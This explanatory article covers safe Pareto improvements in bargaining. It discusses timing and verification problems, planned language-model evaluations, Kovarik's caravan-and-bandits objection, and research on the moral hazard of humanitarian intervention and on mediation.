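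The theorem assumes that B won't respond in this way. It still holds under that assumption, but there is much less reason to believe the assumption. The proposed repair is for A to make its additions only if B accepts at least as much as B would have accepted without them. If B then removed slot 1 from its set, it would lose the fallback and risk getting nothing. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but still needs to be worked out formally. It would protect A only against counterparts that want the fallback, so it wouldn't help if B stays out and judges A by coarse facts.

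### Committing at the same time

The theorem also assumes that the parties choose their programs independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that each party must either believe that its own choice is almost no evidence about the other's, or ignore whatever evidence it is. Two copies of the same AI model would have trouble holding that belief, since each could expect the other to choose as it does.

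In practice, one party may commit first and announce its commitment. The other can then choose its program in response, and the first party may have anticipated that response when choosing its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that a first mover's decision to renegotiate could reveal private information, such as how badly it would fare in a conflict. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds without simultaneous commitment, but this needs more careful checking because the order of moves changes the parties' incentives.

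### Knowing what the other party would have done

A renegotiation program has to work out what the counterpart's default program would have done. Otherwise the counterpart could demand more because it expects to renegotiate, then claim that it would have made the same demand anyway. A party can guard against this by taking part only if the counterpart's demands don't depend on whether the party takes part, a condition called participation independence, but it must be able to check that the condition holds. The proposed repair requires even more information, because the party must find out which outcomes the counterpart would have accepted if the party had offered no fallback.

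This is easy to check for programs of a few lines, since one can run them against different opponents. It is much harder to check for governments, or for AI systems built from large neural networks. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is idealized, but suggest that it could still be informative about parties with some ability to make conditional promises. For example, countries could pass climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass similar ones.

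DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might make such checks unnecessary. If A delegates all its negotiations to an AI system with a surrogate goal, B might only need to verify that the system has that goal, because the system would have its own reason not to provoke threats. Whether this works is an open question, and the system may have to adopt the goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

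### How early choices can remove the option

An earlier commitment may prevent parties from using an SPI that they would prefer. Suppose a developer has its AI system bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource and to fight a real war if anyone refuses. The successor then can't switch to a simulated war, even if both sides would prefer one. The developer could have kept this option open, without changing the 60% demand, by adding that the successor may settle a conflict in any way that both sides prefer to a real war.

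Safety rules can have the same effect. For example, the ban on unapproved value changes described earlier would stop AI systems from adopting surrogate goals after a war that killed everyone who could approve them.

A party can also lose the option of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) by removing its counterpart's reason to take part. Waiting may do this as easily as acting too soon. If SPIs turn out to be harder to agree on once one side has committed, a party that holds back until it understands the problem may wait too long. General advice to delay commitments is therefore not safe either.

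DiGiovanni thinks AI systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort by researchers, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. Less capable systems, or the people in charge of them, could make binding mistakes first, and systems may improve at other skills without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. An AI system's views on decision theory may also depend on what earlier systems and people happened to believe, because experience doesn't necessarily correct mistakes in such views.

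### Planned tests and first results

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, which DiGiovanni wrote, proposes to test whether language models make mistakes that could rule out SPIs. The tests would look for several kinds of failure:

- The model recommends or makes a commitment that is incompatible with later SPIs, including when a user asks for one.
- The model doesn't suggest an SPI in a situation that clearly calls for it.
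- The model has read an explanation of SPIs but gives wrong answers about what counts as one.
- The model rejects an SPI because of a clear error about the other party's incentives, or treats a disputed question in the theory as settled.
- The model makes a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs first, although it has the time and tools to do so.

The researchers plan to start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and finally to more elaborate simulations such as *Welfare Diplomacy*. They also want to see whether models do better after just reading about SPIs. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much the behaviour of current models reveals about future ones.

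A separate benchmark would measure how well models can do research on SPIs. Its tasks would include finding errors in theoretical claims, telling important objections from superficial ones, and spotting arguments that confuse different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". The Center plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because AI companies could use it to train models in general reasoning. When the agenda appeared in April 2026, DiGiovanni's informal impression was that models mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. Newer models may do better.

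The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the Center had published a short report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and was still building the benchmark. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out how to continue the tests and which mistakes should count as clear failures. The Center says a shortage of researchers is holding the work back, and it ran a four-week online course in August partly to find people to hire.

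Tests like these can show whether a model carelessly gives up the option of an SPI, but not whether a well-informed party would want to use it. That still depends on the assumptions about punishment, timing and verification.

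## When the expectation of cheaper conflict raises demands

A party that knows beforehand that a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) will make conflict less harmful has a reason to demand more in the negotiation, even if the SPI is demand-preserving. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, where people take more risks because they are protected against the consequences. Someone with theft insurance, for instance, may park their car somewhere cheaper and less secure.

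### How the cost of conflict affects the best demand

Suppose A has no idea what its counterpart will demand, and treats every amount from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Conflict costs each party *c*. If A demands *x*, the two demands are compatible with probability (100 − *x*)/100, so A's average payoff is

*x* · (100 − *x*)/100 − *c* · *x*/100 = *x*(100 − *c* − *x*)/100.

This is zero when *x* is 0 or 100 − *c*, and highest halfway between them, at *x* = 50 − *c*/2. A's best demand therefore rises by 1 each time the cost of conflict falls by 2.

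A demands 30 if conflict costs 40, but does best to demand 50 if an SPI cuts that cost to zero. The table shows how this change affects A and a counterpart whose demands really are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Situation | A's demand | Chance of conflict | A's average payoff | Counterpart's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SPI | 30 | 30% | 9 | 12.5 |
| SPI, and A keeps its old demand | 30 | 30% | 21 | 24.5 |
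| SPI, and A has raised its demand | 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| A has raised its demand, but the counterpart declines the SPI | 50 | 50% | 5 | −7.5 |

If A keeps its demand unchanged, the SPI gains each party 12. If A raises its demand, it gains another 4, but the counterpart's gain falls to zero. If the counterpart then declines the SPI, conflict still costs 40, and both parties are worse off than if the SPI had never been considered.

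A smaller cut can be worse for the counterpart. If the SPI halves each party's loss in a conflict to 20, A demands 40, and the counterpart averages 10 instead of 12.5. Making conflict less harmful can even increase the total harm it does. If each party's loss in a conflict falls from 80 to 40, A's best demand rises from 10 to 30 and the chance of conflict rises from 10% to 30%. Each party's average loss from conflict then rises from 8 to 12.

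The effect depends on A being unsure what the counterpart will demand. If A were certain that the counterpart would demand 50, A would demand 50 whether conflict cost 40 or nothing. In the version of the game where each party demands either 40 or 60, cutting the cost from 40 to zero raises A's demand from 40 to 60 only if A thinks the chance that the counterpart will demand 60 is between 20% and 33%.

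### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

A counterpart that foresees higher demands may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni suggests two conditions that it might impose on A:

- Participation independence: A's demands are the same as if the counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: A's demands are the same as if A had known, before setting them, that the counterpart would not take part.

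In DiGiovanni's working definitions, both conditions also require A's strategy to be demand-preserving. Participation independence requires that A would still have chosen the same underlying strategy if the counterpart had stayed out. Foreknowledge independence requires that A would still have chosen it if A had believed the counterpart would stay out.

The difference matters because A may have to set its demand before it knows whether the counterpart will take part. The table applies both conditions to the example in which the SPI cuts the cost of conflict from 40 to zero.

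| A's policy | Demand if the counterpart takes part | Demand if it declines | Demand if A had known it would decline | Participation independent? | Foreknowledge independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Demand 50, expecting the counterpart to take part | 50 | 50 | 30 | Yes | No |
| Demand 50 from participants and 30 from others | 50 | 30 | 30 | No | No |

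The argument for participation independence is that it protects the counterpart from a penalty for joining. Suppose the SPI halves the loss from conflict to 20, and A demands 40 from a counterpart that joins and 30 from one that declines. The counterpart averages 10 if it joins and 12.5 if it declines, so it should decline. If A demands 40 either way, the counterpart averages 10 if it joins and 2 if it declines, so it should join.

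In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, participation independence follows almost immediately, because the parties choose their programs independently and renegotiation preserves their demands. Participation independence and the no-punishment assumptions are together enough for each party to prefer taking part.

But under participation independence, A can still demand 40 because it expects an SPI. The counterpart in the example joins and gets 10, although it would have got 12.5 if SPIs didn't exist. Foreknowledge independence prevents this. It also limits the damage if the counterpart declines, because A makes the same demand it would have made without an SPI. DiGiovanni values this property for developers who give an AI system an SPI that other systems may refuse to use. If those systems refuse, the developers at least haven't made conflict more likely by raising their own system's demands.

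DiGiovanni says it is less clear what the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is, although some researchers consider it important. One difficulty is that A may have to give something up to satisfy it. Suppose the SPI removes all losses from conflict, A thinks there is a 50% chance the counterpart will take part, and A must make the same demand either way. The table compares A's best demand, 40, with the 30 that foreknowledge independence requires.

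| | A demands 40 | A demands 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff if the counterpart takes part | 24 | 21 |
| A's average payoff if it declines | 8 | 9 |
| Counterpart's average payoff if it takes part | 18 | 24.5 |
| Counterpart's average payoff if it declines | 2 | 12.5 |

Demanding 40 gains A only 1 on average, but the counterpart loses 6.5 if it takes part and 10.5 if it doesn't. A would therefore give up little by promising not to demand 40, and the promise could be worth a lot to the counterpart if A could prove that it had kept its word.

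Foreknowledge independence would also make the timing of surrogate goals more important. An owner who expects a rival to burn money instead of running negative ads has little to lose from refusing every threat. If the owner sets the agent's demands before adding the surrogate goal, they may be too high. An agent that already has the surrogate goal has no such reason to raise its demands. DiGiovanni wants to find out which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to such an agent.

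### The caravan and the bandits

DiGiovanni relates foreknowledge independence to an objection that Vojta Kovarik raised in 2021. In Kovarik's example, a merchant sends a caravan with goods worth 10 through a forest where bandits live. Food costs each side 1. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they forage instead of buying food, so the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get 0.

The bandits can instead ambush the caravan and demand a share. If the caravan gives in, the commotion ruins goods worth 2, and the two sides split the remaining 8. After paying for food, each has 3. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures people on both sides, and each side ends up with -2. By default, the bandits attack and the caravan gives in.

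Under an SPI, the bandits leave their weapons at home, and the merchant responds to their demand as if they were armed. If the merchant gives in, nothing gets damaged and each side gets a payoff of 4. If the merchant resists, the caravan travels on with all its goods and the bandits lose only the cost of their food. The table gives the merchant's payoff first.

| Merchant's orders | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
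|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

With the orders held fixed, both sides gain from the SPI. The bandits do better by using it whatever the orders are. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits does better by ordering the caravan to resist, which yields 9 instead of 4. The bandits then get −1, whereas they would have gotten 3 without SPIs.

That is the equilibrium if rational players play this game once. If the bandits could also disband and become farmers, which is worth 1 to them, they would do so and the merchant would keep 9. This result sounds good only because the demands come from bandits. Kovarik also considers rangers who take a share of the goods in return for keeping the forest clear of monsters. If they leave, a merchant who sends a caravan loses 1. The merchant therefore stays at home and gets 0, and the rangers become farmers and get 1, although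 each side had 3 before.

The same thing can happen without anyone planning it. Kovarik imagines large populations of merchants and bandits who meet at random, with more successful strategies becoming more common. Using the SPI spreads among the bandits first. If a fraction ε of them still come armed, a caravan that resists averages a payoff of 9(1 − ε) − 2ε, and one that gives in averages 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. Resisting is better once more than half of the bandits have switched to the SPI, so it spreads too, and the bandits eventually become farmers if they have that option.

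Repeated play allows better outcomes. If the same merchant and bandits meet indefinitely and care about their average payoffs, they can keep using the SPI with the caravan giving in, which gives them 4 each per round. The bandits threaten to bring weapons again if the merchant ever orders the caravan to resist. The merchant could then get at most 3 per round, so the threat deters the merchant from giving that order. But many other equilibria are possible.

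The bandits may instead be able to commit visibly before the merchant gives any orders. If they commit to coming armed, the merchant orders the caravan to give in and the bandits get 3. If they commit to the SPI, the merchant orders the caravan to resist and the bandits get minus 1. They therefore refuse the SPI, and both sides miss the outcome that would have given each of them 4.

### Promising not to harden

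One reply to Kovarik is that a merchant who adopts the SPI must also promise not to become more resistant to demands. The merchant should work out how they would respond if all demands were armed, then respond to unarmed demands in the same way. The bandits should not accept a promise only to treat both kinds of demand alike, because the merchant could keep that promise while resisting both.

Kovarik agreed that such a promise would solve the problem, but had no idea how anyone could make it. If SPIs are common, it may be unclear what a merchant would have done if nobody had invented them. A developer could also make an AI system more aggressive without leaving evidence, or come to prefer tougher representatives without noticing. Kovarik thought a very powerful AI system could more realistically make the promise than people or companies who keep choosing new systems to represent them.

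Another reply is that a merchant could earn a reputation for keeping the promise. Bandits would then threaten that merchant's caravans with toy guns and everyone else's with real ones, giving the honest merchant an advantage over competitors. Kovarik answered that bandits might easily learn which caravans use the SPI but be unable to tell whether a caravan resists more often than it would if SPIs did not exist.

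Oesterheld said that he and his colleagues already knew of this requirement and thought it more realistic than Kovarik did. Suppose two parties send lawyers to play a substitute game in which conflict is harmless, and sign a contract to pay the lawyers only in proportion to the payoffs in that game. A client may beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring this and bargaining as the substitute game requires.

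A client could still hire a tougher lawyer for the occasion. Oesterheld doubted that clients can easily tell which lawyers are tough, while Kovarik suspected that people are better at this than they realize. They agreed that isolated interactions are more promising. Oesterheld also thought the problem would not arise for an agent that changes its goals immediately, because the new goals would guide all its later decisions. The danger is greater if a person plans to use a surrogate goal in twenty years and meanwhile makes many choices based on that plan.

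Kovarik guessed, with about 75% confidence, that SPIs would turn out to resemble informal methods that people already use, with similar benefits and limits.

### The debate over humanitarian intervention

Wars offer some evidence of whether people make riskier demands when they expect protection. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Kuperman argues that promises to protect civilians from atrocities can make armed rebellion look less dangerous and more likely to succeed. Members of a vulnerable group may then rebel, and the government may retaliate against the whole group before outsiders give effective help.

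Kuperman tested this idea on Bosnia and Kosovo by interviewing at least a dozen leaders of each vulnerable group. To guard against self-serving memories, Kuperman compared their accounts with press reports from the time and interviews with their political opponents. The leaders might have rebelled because they didn't believe the other side's threats, expected atrocities anyway, thought they could win alone, or expected outside help. They might also not have been acting strategically, but Kuperman did not test this directly.

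In early 1992, leaders of Bosnia's Muslims twice agreed to divide the republic into ethnic cantons before it left Yugoslavia, and twice backed out. They declared independence in March, and Serb forces responded with a campaign of killing and expulsion. Most of the officials told Kuperman that they had believed the Serb threats and known they could not win alone. They had expected other countries to recognize Bosnia and then defend it. This would also explain why they did not secede in 1991, when many Serb forces were busy in Croatia but other countries weren't yet ready to recognize Bosnia.

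The war lasted three and a half years and killed about 100,000 people before outside intervention changed its course. It ended in a territorial division similar to the one the leaders had rejected. This resembles the last row of the first table above, where a party chooses its demand expecting conflict to do it little harm and then suffers the full harm. But most of the leaders said that if they had known what would happen, they would still have seceded, though only after acquiring more arms and foreign support. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the expectation of help affected when the leaders seceded than that it caused the war.

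In Kosovo, ethnic Albanians suffered much worse discrimination than Bosnia's Muslims had, but remained nonviolent for most of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army began a full rebellion in early 1998. That October, a threat of NATO bombing led the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept a ceasefire and withdraw troops. The rebels used the ceasefire to retake territory and renew their attacks, and Milosevic resumed the war. After NATO began bombing in March 1999, Yugoslav and Serb forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000.

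Kuperman (2007), in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, adds that when intervention helps one rebellion succeed, it encourages others. But two cases chosen to illustrate the hypothesis can't show how often this happens. Kuperman also accepts that intervention has saved thousands of lives, that the prospect of it may have deterred other atrocities, and that some atrocities occur without any rebellion.

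*Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes both supporters and critics of the argument. One critic, Robert Rauchhaus, objects that moral hazard requires hidden actions, as when an insurer can't see how carefully a client drives. Rebellions are usually visible, so outsiders could in principle refuse to help groups that provoke violence. If Rauchhaus is right, the problem may be worse for AI systems than for rebels, because a developer can privately make a system more aggressive.

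In *Some Caution, Please*, Bílková argues that the insurance concept must be redefined to fit humanitarian intervention, and that it should account for how likely genocidal violence is. That likelihood could matter a great deal, since a group that expects to be attacked anyway risks less by rebelling.

Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell*, modelled both sides of the debate over intervention. A credible threat to intervene should deter governments from committing atrocities, but may also encourage weak groups to rebel. In their model, intervention can reduce the harm that conflict does to people if the outside power is strong and neutral enough.

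The comparison with SPIs is imperfect because outside powers often help one side win. Rebels who expect such help may demand more because it would improve their chances in a war, even if the war would be just as destructive. An SPI such as a simulated war is meant to reduce the harm without changing who would win.

According to the stability-instability paradox, two nuclear powers can more safely risk a smaller fight if neither dares to start a nuclear war. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. But they had fought several wars before that, so it is hard to tell whether the weapons made this one more likely or kept it small.

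### Peace talks and secret arming

Formal models can separate the effect of making disputes safer from the effect of helping one side. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds to the demand game a stage in which each party secretly decides whether to buy weapons.

Suppose a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units in dispute, and a strong party beats a weak one 90% of the time. Fighting is worth 72 on average to a strong party facing a weak one, and 40 if both are strong. A strong party that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong prefers fighting to an even split unless it puts the chance of a strong opponent above 69%. Peace talks can prevent some of these wars by letting the parties learn about each other.

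But talks also make it less dangerous to be strong, so more parties arm. Meirowitz and colleagues show that if arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive, peace talks raise the overall chance of war, even though they make any given dispute safer. *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2022) similarly finds that outsiders who indiscriminately make war less destructive raise the probability of conflict. It also finds that most interventions change only the terms of peace and leave the expected loss from war the same.

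Meirowitz and colleagues also found a design that avoids the problem. A mediator hears from each party in private and then proposes a settlement, which either party can reject. The mediator has no inside information and no power to enforce the settlement or pay for it, but can control what the parties learn about each other. Sometimes the mediator keeps a strong party from learning that its opponent is weak, so that the strong party accepts less.

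Mediation works only if weak parties have no reason to pretend to be strong. The best mediation therefore rewards pretending as little as possible, which also reduces what parties could gain by secretly arming. In the model, fewer parties arm and fewer disputes end in war with mediation than with unmediated talks, even though the mediator arrives only after the parties have decided whether to arm.
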